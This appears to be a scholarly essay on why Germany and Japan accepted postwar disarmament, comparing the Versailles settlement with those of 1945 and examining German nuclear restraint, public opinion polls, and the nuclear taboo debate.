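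The broadest commitment came the same year in the Two Plus Four Treaty, in which the two German states and the four wartime Allies settled the terms of reunification. In Article 3, both German governments reaffirm that they renounce making, possessing or controlling nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and they commit the united Germany to the same. The treaty also caps German forces at 370,000. It has no withdrawal clause, whereas a state can leave the NPT on three months' notice.

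In 1990, as in 1954, Germany gave up the weapons as part of a larger bargain, and this time it gained even more. Hardly anyone in West German politics now objected to the nuclear clause or compared it to Versailles. Some time between 1969 and 1990, West German politicians had largely stopped seeing the renunciation as a humiliation.

### A civilian power, and what it does with an army

In a 1990 *Foreign Affairs* article, the political scientist Hanns Maull gave a name to what West Germany had become, calling Germany and Japan the first "civilian powers". Such a state accepts that it must cooperate with others to reach its goals, relies mainly on economic and other non-military means, and is willing to hand authority to international institutions. It keeps military force only as a last resort to protect those non-military means. It also sees these commitments as part of its identity, so it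 would be reluctant to abandon them even if it became strong enough to do so.

Many realists, who expect states to convert economic strength into military strength, predicted the opposite for a united Germany. In *Reluctant Warriors*, Sakaki, Maull and colleagues (2019) compared the two views with three decades of evidence and concluded that German policy had changed a good deal but the underlying culture had not. Germany had about as many troops abroad as Canada, which has less than half as many people. In a 2015 poll, 69 percent of Germans wanted to limit their country's military role in the world and 25 percent wanted a more active one. Maull was judging his own theory, so four episodes deserve a closer look.

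The first is a court ruling. Until the early 1990s, West German governments had held that the Basic Law barred the Bundeswehr from operating outside NATO territory. When Helmut Kohl's government began to send troops on United Nations and NATO missions, opposition parties sued, as did the Free Democrats, members of Kohl's own coalition. In July 1994 the Constitutional Court ruled that the Basic Law allowed Germany to join such missions within a system of collective security, which meant that the earlier restraint had been a political practice rather than a constitutional requirement. The court also ruled that the Bundestag must approve every armed deployment, normally in advance.

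A 2005 statute sets out how the Bundestag approves military deployments. The government must specify a mission's purpose, area, legal basis, maximum troop numbers, duration and cost. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it, and it can recall the troops later. It also elects a commissioner to whom any soldier may complain directly. The Bundestag has approved nearly everything that governments have asked for, so the requirement works mostly by discouraging ministers from proposing missions they could not defend in a public debate. Elected politicians in Germany have to answer personally for each deployment, whereas Japan long left such questions to its Cabinet Legislation Bureau.

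Kosovo was the second test, and it seemed to refute Maull. In March 1999 German aircraft joined NATO's air war against Yugoslavia without a mandate from the UN Security Council. It was the first German combat mission since 1945, and the government that sent them was made up of Social Democrats and Greens, the parties closest to the peace movement. Foreign Minister Joschka Fischer told an angry Green party conference that he had learned two lessons from German history, "never again war" and "never again Auschwitz". He said Serbian violence against Kosovo Albanians had brought the two lessons into conflict.

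Maull replied in 2000 that a civilian power was never supposed to be pacifist. He argued that Germany had acted with its allies, for humanitarian reasons, and had worked hard for a diplomatic settlement. This is a fair reading of his original definition, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since both fighting and refusing to fight can count in its favour. The theory still excludes, for example, a German war fought alone or for territory, and neither has happened. The Kosovo war fits badly with the part of the definition about law.

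Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's refusal to join the 2003 invasion of Iraq was popular. DW (2026) cites a poll in which 80 percent of Germans considered the war unjustified. Germany opposed the invasion in the Security Council alongside France, Russia and China, and risked its relationship with the United States, its main protector. That is difficult to explain if fear of losing American protection drove German policy. But Schröder was fighting a close election when he took this position in 2002. He also ruled out taking part even if the UN approved, which is not how a state devoted to international institutions should behave. And his government let American forces use their German bases throughout the war.

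The fourth test began on 27 February 2022, three days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced a *Zeitenwende*, or turning point. It included weapons for Ukraine and a special fund of 100 billion euros for the Bundeswehr. Germany had long avoided sending arms into a war, but the reversal met little resistance. The armed forces changed more slowly than the policy. TUM (2026), a summary of research from the Technical University of Munich, describes defence structures that remained fragmented and short of resources despite the money. In 2025 parliament amended the constitution again to exempt most defence spending from the limit on public debt.

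Rearming to deter an attack on the alliance fits Maull's definition, which always allowed force for protection. The public seems to see it this way too. *The Berlin Pulse 2025/26* (2025), an annual survey by the Hamburg foundation Körber-Stiftung, found that 72 percent supported doubling defence spending over ten years, while 61 percent rejected a German military leadership role in Europe. Support for a stronger army also does not mean willingness to serve in it, since only 34 percent would fight themselves, according to Euronews' *Deutsche wollen mehr Verteidigung, aber nur 34 Prozent selbst kämpfen* (2026).

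Support for restraint has since grown. In Körber's next survey, published in November 2026, 48 percent wanted Germany to hold back more in international conflicts, up from 43 percent a year earlier, according to Israelnetz's *Mehrheit der Deutschen sieht keine besondere Verantwortung für Israels Sicherheit* (2026). In 2025, 59 percent backed continued arms deliveries to Ukraine. DW's *Weapons, war and wavering trust* (2026) reports that a majority now opposes sending more. These figures suggest that the shock of 2022 changed Germans' views of what they need for their own defence more than their views of what armed force is useful for.

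### Identity or American protection

West Germany could show restraint because the United States protected it. As Sakaki and colleagues acknowledge, it could not have held off the Warsaw Pact's much larger conventional forces without the American nuclear guarantee. Through nuclear sharing, it also had a seat in the group where NATO discusses nuclear policy, and its own pilots trained to drop American bombs. These benefits gave it much less reason to want its own bomb. The timing supports this explanation, because West German interest in nuclear weapons peaked in the late 1950s, when confidence in the Americans was falling.

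Nuclear sharing also shows a limit to what Germans had internalized, or at least to how far public opinion controlled policy. In every poll between 2000 and 2021, a large majority wanted the American nuclear weapons removed from Germany, according to the German foreign-policy magazine IP Quarterly. But about 20 remain at Büchel air base in western Germany, according to *Germany and nuclear deterrence* (2026), published by the Warsaw research institute OSW. After the invasion of Ukraine, the government ordered American F-35 jets to carry them, which parts of the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left Party had previously opposed. Euronews (2026) reported that by May 2026, around 46 percent of Germans supported keeping the bombs as a deterrent against Russia.

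It is hard to tell from Cold War evidence whether West Germany did without a bomb because it saw itself as a civilian power or because the United States protected it, since both were true throughout. Since Donald Trump returned to the White House in 2025, Germans have lost much of their confidence in the American guarantee. If that guarantee was the main reason they did without a bomb, support for a German bomb should now be rising steeply.

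Of the sources for the polls below, the full Körber-Stiftung report has the most complete set of nuclear questions. Defense News' *Most Germans want Europe to have its own nuclear umbrella, poll finds* (2025) covers two rounds of polling from that year. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported a YouGov poll whose date is unclear.

| Question | Poll | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can Germany still rely on the US nuclear umbrella? | Körber, 2025 | 35% | 62% |
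| Should Germany seek a French and British umbrella? | Körber, 2025 | 75% | 24% |
| Should Berlin open talks with Paris and London on a European deterrent? | March 2025, in IP Quarterly | 54% | 37% |
| Should Europe have its own nuclear deterrent? | Forsa, June 2025 | 64% | not given |
| Should Germany acquire its own nuclear weapons? | Körber, 2025 | 17% | 82% |
| Should Germany have its own nuclear weapons? | March 2025, in Defense News | not given | 64% |
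| Should Germany have its own nuclear weapons? | YouGov, in TASS | 34% | 49% |

Between about half and more than four-fifths of Germans oppose a German bomb, depending on the survey, so no single number is settled. Part of the gap is probably due to method, since only 1 percent of respondents gave no opinion in Körber's survey, compared with about a sixth in YouGov's. But opponents outnumber supporters in both, even though most Germans no longer trust the American nuclear umbrella. This suggests that American protection is not the whole explanation for their opposition. It does not prove a general aversion to nuclear weapons, because three-quarters would accept protection from French and British ones.

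### The search for a second umbrella

Government policy follows the same line. In February 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz confirmed that Germany was talking to France about nuclear deterrence. Any arrangement would have to supplement NATO's nuclear sharing and respect Germany's obligations under international law. But his defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said that a debate about a European deterrent sent the wrong signal. OSW found support for a German bomb only among some members of the far-right Alternative for Germany, and none of the parties had adopted the idea.

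On 2 March President Emmanuel Macron set out a doctrine of "forward deterrence", which extends France's nuclear protection to willing European partners. France and Germany then set up a nuclear steering group. A senior Pentagon official's remarks suggested that the Trump administration tacitly approved (Höller 2026, *France, Germany create panel to advance shared nuclear deterrence plans*). In July a French nuclear-capable Rafale jet visited the German air base at Nörvenich, and Merz announced that German conventional forces would join a French nuclear exercise. France keeps all control over the weapons and any decision to use them (Höller 2026, *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence 'vanguard' in Europe*). Germany's role therefore stays within Article 3 of the Two Plus Four Treaty.

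Merz said that earlier German leaders had turned down French offers, but that "the world we live in today requires new answers", according to the South China Morning Post's *France and Germany reach nuclear deal as Europe builds up defences* (2026). He also said that Germany would take part with conventional means "for now". The government has been more guarded about money. After a media report in August claimed that it was considering contributing to nuclear weapons sites in France or Britain, a deputy spokesman denied this and said that deterrence took place within the transatlantic alliance, according to ntv's *Bundesregierung lehnt Finanzierung von Atomwaffen ab* (2026).

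Nonetheless, people now discuss a German bomb in public. Greenpeace campaigns against nuclear weapons, but its *Die Bombe für Deutschland* assesses three options: a German nuclear force, a French-British umbrella and a joint European deterrent. Under Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's distinction, the talks with France are a dispute about how the renunciation applies, while a debate about a national bomb is about whether it should apply at all. That debate has so far taken place mostly in the media.

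According to OSW, analysts describe Germany as a threshold state that could acquire nuclear weapons within a few years, given the political will and the money. A plant at Gronau already enriches uranium for power stations, but German industry makes neither submarine-launched missiles nor land-based medium-range ones. OSW expects the consensus to come under serious strain only if the United States withdraws its nuclear umbrella, or if the non-proliferation regime decays and no European alternative exists. The French offer therefore matters for German restraint, but it may not last. France elects a new president in 2027, and *Macron's Nuclear Gamble* (2026) describes an attempt to build the new arrangement faster than French politics can dismantle it.

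## Why the 1945 settlements took root and the Versailles disarmament did not

In March 1935, less than sixteen years after Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles, Adolf Hitler announced that it was bringing back conscription. Article 9 and Adenauer's renunciation have both lasted much longer. Comparing Germany's settlements after the two world wars holds the country constant, but almost everything else about them differed.

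### The Versailles clauses and how Germany evaded them

Part V of the treaty limited the German army to 100,000 men, including at most 4,000 officers, and allowed it only to keep order at home and control the borders. Germany could have no air force, tanks, submarines or poison gas, and it had to abolish conscription and dissolve its General Staff. *Part V of the Versailles Treaty* (1919), as published by the Nuremberg Trials Project, also sets terms of service of twelve years for soldiers and twenty-five for new officers. Long terms prevent an army from quickly building a large reserve by training recruits for a year and sending them home.

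Part V of the Versailles treaty opens by presenting German disarmament as a step towards limiting the arms of all nations. The German delegates offered to accept its main ideas if Germany could join the League of Nations at once as an equal and if other states also abolished conscription within two years. According to the notes in the U.S. State Department's *Chapter I.—Effectives and cadres of the German Army (Art. 159 to 163)*, the Allies replied that Germany must disarm first and unconditionally. General disarmament never followed, so later German governments could argue that the victors had failed to keep their side of the bargain.

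Three Allied control commissions, for the army, navy and air force, supervised Germany's disarmament. Their inspectors could go anywhere in the country as often as they liked, at German expense (U.S. State Department, *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*). But they could only report violations and ask their governments to act. The fullest account of their work is *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), a study for the US arms control agency. The army commission had 337 officers and about 700 men for the whole country. It started late because the treaty took effect only in January 1920, and by then hundreds of thousands of weapons had passed into civilian hands. German liaison officers stalled visits or failed to turn up. When France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in 1923 over unpaid reparations, inspections stopped almost completely.

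The commissions nevertheless inspected about 7,000 factories, and by 1923, according to the French general in charge, they had destroyed more war material than Germany had owned in 1914. But a general inspection in late 1924 found that the German army had rebuilt its General Staff under another name and was training short-term recruits. Britain wanted to end the inspections anyway, and the last commission left on 31 January 1927.

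Four weeks later, the army's commander told the cabinet about the army's hidden stocks, which included about 350,000 rifles, 12,000 machine guns and 675 artillery pieces, but only enough ammunition for one day of battle. The navy had secretly financed a Dutch front company that designed submarines, and shipyards in Spain and Finland later built prototypes. *Sowing the Wind*, published by War on the Rocks, describes how German officers trained alongside Soviet ones at secret bases in the Soviet Union for flying, tank warfare and chemical weapons. About 120 German fighter pilots had trained at the Lipetsk flying school by 1933.

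Historians disagree about how much Germany's evasions before 1933 mattered. Burns and Urquidi conclude that they did not significantly increase its military strength, since in 1931 the army had ten working tanks and seventy aircraft. The University of Notre Dame's *Historian offers first deep dive into secret German-Soviet alliance that laid groundwork* describes the archival research of Ian Johnson, who argues that Germany could not have started the Second World War without the secret work. He traces almost every tank it had in 1939 to engineering done in the Soviet Union. The two views are compatible, because the secret work could add few weapons at the time and still give German engineers knowledge that inspectors could not confiscate. The disarmament clauses kept Germany weak for about fifteen years but did not make it less able to rearm later.

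Burns and Urquidi cite research on the army's mobilization plans which found that the evasion did not speed up significantly from 1927 to 1933, after the inspectors had left. German governments feared sanctions and did not want to harm their foreign policy, foreign attachés were still watching, and after 1929 there was little money. This fits Hurd's account of self-interested compliance. Hitler ordered the army trebled in late 1933, and in March 1935 he revealed an air force and announced an army of 36 divisions. The League Council condemned him in April. In June Britain signed a naval agreement with him that in effect ended the treaty's naval clauses too.

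### Who defended the clauses

Hardly anyone in power in Germany supported the Versailles disarmament. Leading members of every cabinet in the 1920s knew in general terms that the army was secretly rearming, and some helped. Many Germans approved of disarmament on moral or political grounds, but in public life mainly pacifists and some Social Democrats defended it. In December 1926 the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann described the army's dealings with the Soviet Union in the Reichstag, the German parliament. The government fell the next day, but the rearmament programme continued. In 1931 Germany's highest court sentenced Carl von Ossietzky, who edited the weekly *Die Weltbühne*, to eighteen months in prison for publishing an article about the secret air force.

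The Versailles disarmament clauses fail Stinchcombe's test of legitimacy, because German judges helped the people who broke them. Japanese governments, by contrast, felt they had to reconcile their policies with Article 9 even when they disliked it.

Some of the enforcers had also stopped believing in the disarmament clauses. The Allies knew enough to act, but they disagreed about whether the clauses were worth enforcing. The British military attaché in Berlin, Colonel James Marshall-Cornwall, wrote in his report on 1931 that "petty restrictions engender petty evasions". In 1933 France compiled a dossier on German rearmament and wanted to take it to the League. The British War Office agreed with about nine-tenths of the evidence, but the Foreign Office blocked the plan because it still hoped for a general disarmament agreement.

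### Defeat, occupation and purges

The most familiar explanation is that Germany's defeat in 1918 was incomplete. The army asked for an armistice while it was still in France and Belgium. Friedrich Ebert, the head of the new government, told returning troops that no enemy had defeated them, and in November 1919 Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg told a parliamentary inquiry that the army had been stabbed in the back. Anyone who believed this saw the treaty as the work of traitors and defending it as treason. Nobody could tell that story convincingly in 1945, when Allied armies held all of Germany and bombing had burned down most of Japan's large cities.

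Complete defeat probably discredited both armies, but it did less to make people accept guilt. In American surveys from the first years of the occupation, about seven in ten Germans did not hold their country responsible for the war, according to German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS-Umfragen*. An occupied population's initial goodwill is a poor guide to what follows. *Occupational Hazards* (Edelstein 2004), a comparison of 24 military occupations since 1815, found that American troops who entered the Rhineland in 1918 expected hatred and met almost none.

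After 1918 the Allies occupied only the Rhineland and left the rest of the German state alone. Edelstein calls this a security occupation, which aims only to stop a country becoming a threat. In 1945 the victors also set out to rebuild the political and economic systems of Germany and Japan, which he calls a comprehensive occupation. He puts the occupying forces at about 400,000 in West Germany and initially 450,000 in Japan.

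These occupations probably helped disarmament most by abolishing the armed forces altogether. The Versailles treaty left a small professional army under its old officers, and Burns and Urquidi report that historians agree it became almost "a state within a state". Its commander, General Hans von Seeckt, wrote in 1922 that even official knowledge of the Soviet negotiations must be kept from the government. After 1945, West Germany had no army for ten years and Japan had none for five, so nobody had a command, a budget or a secret depot with which to organize evasion.

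The Allies removed other elites much less thoroughly. In Japan the Americans barred about 200,000 people from public office but kept the emperor and governed through the existing bureaucracy. Kishi, a wartime minister, was prime minister by 1957. By 1949 the Allies had also given up on removing former Nazis in Germany, because the Cold War made rebuilding more urgent. Kater's *Problems of Political Reeducation in West Germany, 1945-1960* calls the effort to re-educate the Germans "lengthy and tortuous". Both countries therefore kept the new rules while many of the old officials, businessmen and judges stayed in place.

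### What Germans believed under occupation

The American military government in Germany (OMGUS) surveyed public opinion from October 1945. Its surveys are the best evidence on whether public opinion changed before the new institutions were set up, and they suggest it did not. In eleven surveys between November 1945 and December 1946, an average of 47 percent called National Socialism a good idea badly carried out and 41 percent called it a bad idea, according to German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey of Trends in German Public Opinion (1945–47)*. A longer series, the *OMGUS Survey of Trends in German Public Opinion (1945–48)*, put the "good idea badly carried out" share at 52 percent in 1947, two points higher than in 1945.

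Young Germans were the least repentant. The *OMGUS Survey of Trends in Attitudes toward National Socialism (1945–47)* reports that in August 1947, 68 percent of people under 30 gave this answer, as did 64 percent of Protestants and 60 percent of people with eight years of schooling. Those under 30 had gone to school under Hitler, and they would be the new republic's voters and officials for decades.

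Germans who called Nazism "a good idea badly carried out" may have supported dictatorship or only missed full employment, and people may have hesitated to speak frankly to an occupying power. Only 10 to 15 percent hoped for a new strong leader or a revival of the old national spirit, so approving of the past did not mean wanting it back. The surveys also asked about Nazism, not war, and someone who remembered Nazism fondly could still be sick of war. But the surveys rule out the idea that most Germans first rejected the old regime and then built institutions to match. The Basic Law came into force in 1949, when opinion was still almost evenly divided, and attitudes changed while people lived under it.

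### Money

The Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Western Europe, began in 1948, and West Germany's economy grew very fast in the 1950s. People who are doing well have less reason to overturn a settlement. In Japan, however, aid can't directly explain why people accepted the settlement, since the country paid twice as much towards the costs of the occupation as it received from the United States. Both countries already had skilled workers and modern industry, which Edelstein thinks made the occupations cheaper and easier to sustain.

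Germany's economy also recovered between the wars. Large American loans followed the Dawes Plan of 1924, which eased reparations, and in the 1928 election the Nazis won under 3 percent of the vote. After three years of depression, they won 37 percent. Economic conditions therefore help explain who governed Germany, and so why a government eventually repudiated the disarmament clauses. But Germany kept evading the clauses throughout the recovery, so the evasion needs another explanation.

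### Protection against a shared enemy

Edelstein's main explanation is the Soviet threat. Occupations need time, but the longer they last, the more the occupied population resents them and the more the occupier's voters want to leave. In his view, an external threat that both sides recognize solves both problems. John McCloy, the senior American official in West Germany from 1949 to 1952, recalled that Americans "could do no wrong" in Berlin, where the Soviet threat was closest, and met more criticism elsewhere. Yoshida wrote that the Japanese had reason to be grateful to MacArthur if only because he had kept Soviet forces out of Hokkaido, the northernmost main island. Edelstein notes that Stalin had probably already given up on Japan, but the threat's effect depended on what the Japanese believed.

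American protection after 1945 also made disarmament less dangerous for Japan and West Germany than it had been for Germany after Versailles. In 1929 Poland had an army of more than 250,000 men and France had more than 350,000 in Europe. Britain and Italy guaranteed Germany's western border in 1925, but nobody guaranteed its border with Poland. In March 1933 the German army command estimated that it had enough ammunition to fight Poland for fourteen days. A German officer could break the treaty and sincerely believe he was defending his country, and Marshall-Cornwall thought the evasions he had seen were for self-defence.

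But the same threat led the Americans to press both countries to rearm, so the rules that took root were milder than the original ones. That makes the comparison with Versailles somewhat unfair, because the interwar Allies never tested whether Germany would have obeyed a rule that allowed it a larger army and banned only certain weapons.

### A voice for the defeated

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry offers another explanation in *After Victory* (2001), which compares the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945 with the end of the Cold War. A state that has just won a war can impose what it likes, but its advantage will not last. It can preserve more of its gains by joining institutions that limit what it can do and give weaker states a say. The weaker states then have less to fear from the winner and less reason to wait for a chance to overturn the settlement. Ikenberry thinks the United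 States did this most fully after 1945, and that democracies can make such commitments more credibly because other states can see how they make decisions and can lobby them.

West Germany fits this well. It became a founding member of the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951, while still under occupation, and joined NATO in 1955. After the First World War, Germany had almost no say over the Treaty of Versailles and had to wait until 1926 to join the League of Nations. But it kept evading the treaty's disarmament terms even after it joined the League and received a permanent seat on its Council.

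This may be because Germany's seat on the League Council brought no relief from the disarmament clauses. Article 164 of the treaty allowed the Council to change the limits on German armaments once Germany joined the League, but the Council never did. The Brussels Treaty powers, by contrast, lifted the conventional limits Adenauer had accepted. West German governments could therefore get rid of a limit they disliked by asking, which gave them less reason to evade it.

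Japan fits Ikenberry's account less well. Asia had no equivalent of NATO for Japan to join, so Japan had only a treaty with the United States. The first version, signed in 1951, let American troops put down riots inside Japan at the Japanese government's request. A disarmament rule can therefore last even if the disarmed country has no seat in multilateral institutions. Japan did have informal influence over the United States, and Yoshida used it, but this supports only a much weaker claim than Ikenberry's.

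### What other occupations add

Three countries are too few to settle this, but Edelstein studies a larger set of occupations. He looks at three conditions: whether the occupied population needed help to rebuild, whether it shared an external threat with the occupier, and whether the occupier's promise to leave was credible. He counts an occupation as a success if it secured the occupier's long-term interests at a reasonable cost.

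| Condition in Edelstein's 24 cases | Success | Mixed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population needed help: yes | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Population needed help: partly | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Population needed help: no | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Threat: external and shared | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Threat: internal | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Threat: none | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Promise to leave: highly credible | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Promise to leave: fairly credible | 3 | 1 | 2 |
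| Promise to leave: not credible | 0 | 2 | 10 |

The two German occupations are the most useful comparison. Edelstein judges that both times Germans needed help and the Allies' promise to leave was credible, so only the shared threat differs among his three conditions. His judgment that Germans needed help after 1918 is debatable, because the fighting had hardly touched German towns. Austria after 1945 also allows a comparison, since the western occupation succeeded and the Soviet one in the east failed, but those two differed in both the shared threat and the credibility of the promise to leave.

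The length of enforcement explains little of the difference. Allied inspectors worked in Germany for seven years after 1920, and the last occupation troops left the Rhineland in 1930, whereas the occupation of Japan lasted less than seven years. By Edelstein's dates, the median failed occupation lasted twelve years and the median successful one seven. But he counts length against an occupation when judging its success, so these medians don't show that long occupations cause failure. American troops also stayed in West Germany and Japan as allies, so enforcement there had no clear end.

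All seven cases with a shared external threat date from the end of the Second World War and the start of the Cold War, so the threat's effect cannot be separated from that of other unusual conditions in those years, such as total defeat and American wealth. The only success from another period is the occupation of France from 1815 to 1818. It supports Ikenberry's argument better than Edelstein's, because there was no shared threat and the victors admitted France to their meetings as a great power when they withdrew.

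The later occupations in the data mostly fit Edelstein's argument. Vietnam in Cambodia and Israel in Lebanon faced divided populations and no shared external enemy, and he counts both as failures. In 2004 he did not classify the occupations of Bosnia, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq because they were still going on, but he expected the one in Iraq to fail. Afghanistan was later an unusually clear test of what happens when an enforcer leaves. The government the Americans had supported for twenty years collapsed in August 2021, while their last troops were withdrawing. Edelstein's later book, which the Cato Institute's *Occupational Hazards* introduces, covers 26 cases and again finds that success takes a long and massive commitment, which provokes nationalist resistance.

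Edelstein's successes are not all cases of internalization, though, because he measures whether an occupation left a friendly government, not whether the country accepted the rules imposed on it. He counts the Soviet occupation of North Korea as a success because the country stayed in the communist bloc. He also counts Italy, but the limits that the 1947 peace treaty placed on its armed forces lasted only until 1951, when the Western powers released it from them.

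The differences between Japan and West Germany show that some conditions were not necessary for a lasting settlement. Japan kept its head of state and its bureaucracy, joined no multilateral alliance and received little net aid. Both countries had five things that interwar Germany lacked: complete defeat, the abolition of the old armed forces, a comprehensive occupation, American protection against a shared enemy, and an enforcer willing to relax the rules. These arrived together in 1945, so comparing the three countries cannot show how much each contributed. The record of German evasion after Versailles gives some reason to stress the abolition of the old armed forces and American protection. The people who hid the rifles belonged to an army that the victors had left in place, and they feared a war with Poland in which nobody had promised to help Germany.

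## Nuclear weapons: whether non-use since 1945 rests on a taboo

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since, though no victor ever imposed a rule against it. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and both the United States and the Soviet Union have lost wars to opponents who had none.

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald offered the best-known explanation for the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945 in a 1999 article and a 2007 book, both called *The Nuclear Taboo*. She argued that fear of retaliation was only part of the reason. In her account, Americans, and later others, came to see nuclear weapons as unacceptable, so leaders held back even when the enemy could not retaliate. She defines a taboo strictly, as having qualities of "absoluteness, unthinkingness, and taken-for-grantedness", so a leader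 who fully shares it never considers using nuclear weapons.

Tannenwald thinks the taboo can restrain a government through its leaders' consciences and through opinion at home and abroad. A president who finds the idea of using nuclear weapons horrifying has internalized the norm. If the president only fears that voters or allies would be horrified, the restraint is a calculation, but it makes sense only if enough other people have internalized the norm.

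### Four American decisions

In 1945 hardly anyone in the American government thought the atomic bomb was off limits. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that he had never heard a responsible official suggest not using it. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Harry Truman ordered that nobody drop another without his permission, and told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. This was a personal reaction to bombings that had already happened. Tannenwald uses 1945 as her baseline because it shows what the United States did before there was a taboo.

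In November 1950, during the Korean War, Truman told reporters that the United States was considering using the bomb, and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington in alarm. The United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union only a few. There were military reasons for restraint, because Korea had few suitable targets and planners wanted to save the bombs for a war in Europe. But officials also worried about opinion, especially in Asia. One warned that atomic bombing would affect world opinion very differently from conventional bombing, even if the military results were the same.

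Truman's successor, Dwight Eisenhower, resented this constraint. According to the minutes of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953, he and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. This is some of the best evidence for both sides of the debate, because the two men evidently felt the taboo's pressure but had not internalized it.

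The United States fought in Vietnam for years and lost without using nuclear weapons. When the American commander began secretly planning for their possible use in 1968, President Lyndon Johnson had the planning stopped. In 1972, Richard Nixon told his adviser Henry Kissinger that he would rather use the nuclear bomb, and Kissinger answered that this would be too much. Although North Vietnam could not retaliate, it had Soviet and Chinese backers who could. Scientists advising the Pentagon had also concluded in 1966 that small nuclear weapons would achieve little against troops scattered in a jungle.

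During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector. The Bush administration hinted at terrible consequences if Iraq used chemical weapons, but Secretary of State James Baker wrote in his memoirs that the president had already decided against responding with nuclear weapons. General Colin Powell looked into nuclear options at the defence secretary's request and found that badly damaging a single armoured division would take a considerable number of weapons.

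Tannenwald's best evidence is the change across these four cases. Officials treated the bomb as an ordinary weapon in 1945, argued about the political damage from using it in the 1950s, and barely discussed it in 1991. We would not expect this from deterrence alone, because Iraq was less able to retaliate than the Soviet-backed enemies of earlier decades. But the United States was winning easily in 1991 with conventional weapons that had become far more accurate, so it had little reason to want a nuclear one.

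To separate the effect of a taboo from that of deterrence, a researcher needs a case in which the enemy could not retaliate, the bomb would have been useful, and leaders are on record rejecting its use as wrong. None of the four cases fully meets these conditions. Korea probably comes closest, but the leaders in that case wanted to get rid of the taboo.

### Deterrence, reputation and precedent

Deterrence can explain why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other with nuclear weapons. Each could have destroyed the other, which was reason enough for restraint without a taboo. Deterrence explains less about why nuclear states did not use the bomb in wars against countries that lacked it, such as the Soviet war in Afghanistan or Britain's war with Argentina over the Falkland Islands in 1982.

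T. V. Paul proposed an explanation between the two in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), and Scott Sagan of Stanford University has made a similar argument. In their view, leaders hold back because using the bomb would ruin their country's reputation and set a precedent that others might follow. Each year without nuclear use makes the consequences of the first breach worse. Such a tradition is weaker than a taboo, because a leader who obeys it is still weighing consequences and could decide differently in a bad enough war.

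Paul's account, which is based on reputation, matches what leaders said in private better than Tannenwald's strict definition does. But reputation alone cannot explain non-use, because a country loses its reputation only if others think it has done something wrong. Paul's account therefore still requires others to hold a norm against using nuclear weapons, even if the leader does not.

Some scholars think the debate over whether norms or interests explain non-use is badly framed, because each side groups together mechanisms that can have opposite effects. Deterrence might work because retaliation would be so damaging, or because the threat of it is believable. People might object to nuclear weapons themselves, or only to killing civilians on a huge scale.

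These explanations for non-use have different implications for small, accurate nuclear weapons. Crews can set the American B61-12 bomb to explode with a force of 300 to 50,000 tons of TNT, compared with about 15,000 for the Hiroshima bomb. In 2009 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimated that an attack on China's missile silos with large warheads would kill three to four million people, while one with small, accurate warheads might kill fewer than a thousand. Such weapons make nuclear use more likely if deterrence depends on how destructive nuclear war would be, but less likely if it depends on how credible the threats are. Someone who objects to any use of nuclear weapons should object to small ones too, while someone who objects to civilian deaths may not.

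People on both sides can therefore appeal to humanitarian norms. When American Catholic bishops condemned deterrence in the 1980s because it threatened mass slaughter, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter answered that the remedy was more accurate weapons. If his side won this argument, a line between precise and indiscriminate weapons could replace the one between nuclear and conventional weapons. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, this would look like a dispute over how the norm against nuclear use applies, but it could end that norm without anyone openly rejecting it.

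### What the public would accept

Researchers have also tested whether ordinary people share the taboo. Americans have become less supportive of the 1945 bombings, though judging a past war is not much like deciding what to do in a new one. Just after the war, according to War on the Rocks, 54 percent supported dropping both bombs and another 23 percent wished Truman had quickly used many more. By 2015, 29 percent supported dropping both and 3 percent wanted more.

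For *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino gave Americans a fictional news story about terrorists with a weapons laboratory in Syria. In one version, a nuclear strike was twice as likely to destroy the laboratory as a conventional one but would kill 25,000 civilians instead of 100. Even so, 39 percent preferred the nuclear strike, and 52 percent said they would approve if they learned of it afterwards, according to Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms*. The researchers concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and that people who oppose their use mostly fear setting a precedent.

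*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) then recreated Truman's choice in a survey. In its scenario, Iran attacks the United States, which must choose between finishing a ground war that would kill another 20,000 Americans and bombing an Iranian city to shock Iran into surrender. One group of respondents considered a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, another a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million, and a third a conventional strike that would kill 100,000 (Washington Monthly, *Nuclear Testing*). About 60 percent said they would approve of the strike that killed 2 million if the president ordered it (Stanford News, 2017).

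The comparison between the two groups with 100,000 deaths is better evidence about the taboo than that alarming number, because only the weapon differs. According to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, 67 percent preferred the conventional strike to the ground war, and about 56 percent preferred the nuclear one. Aversion to nuclear weapons in particular therefore reduced support by about eleven points, and most of the support for destroying a city did not depend on the weapon.

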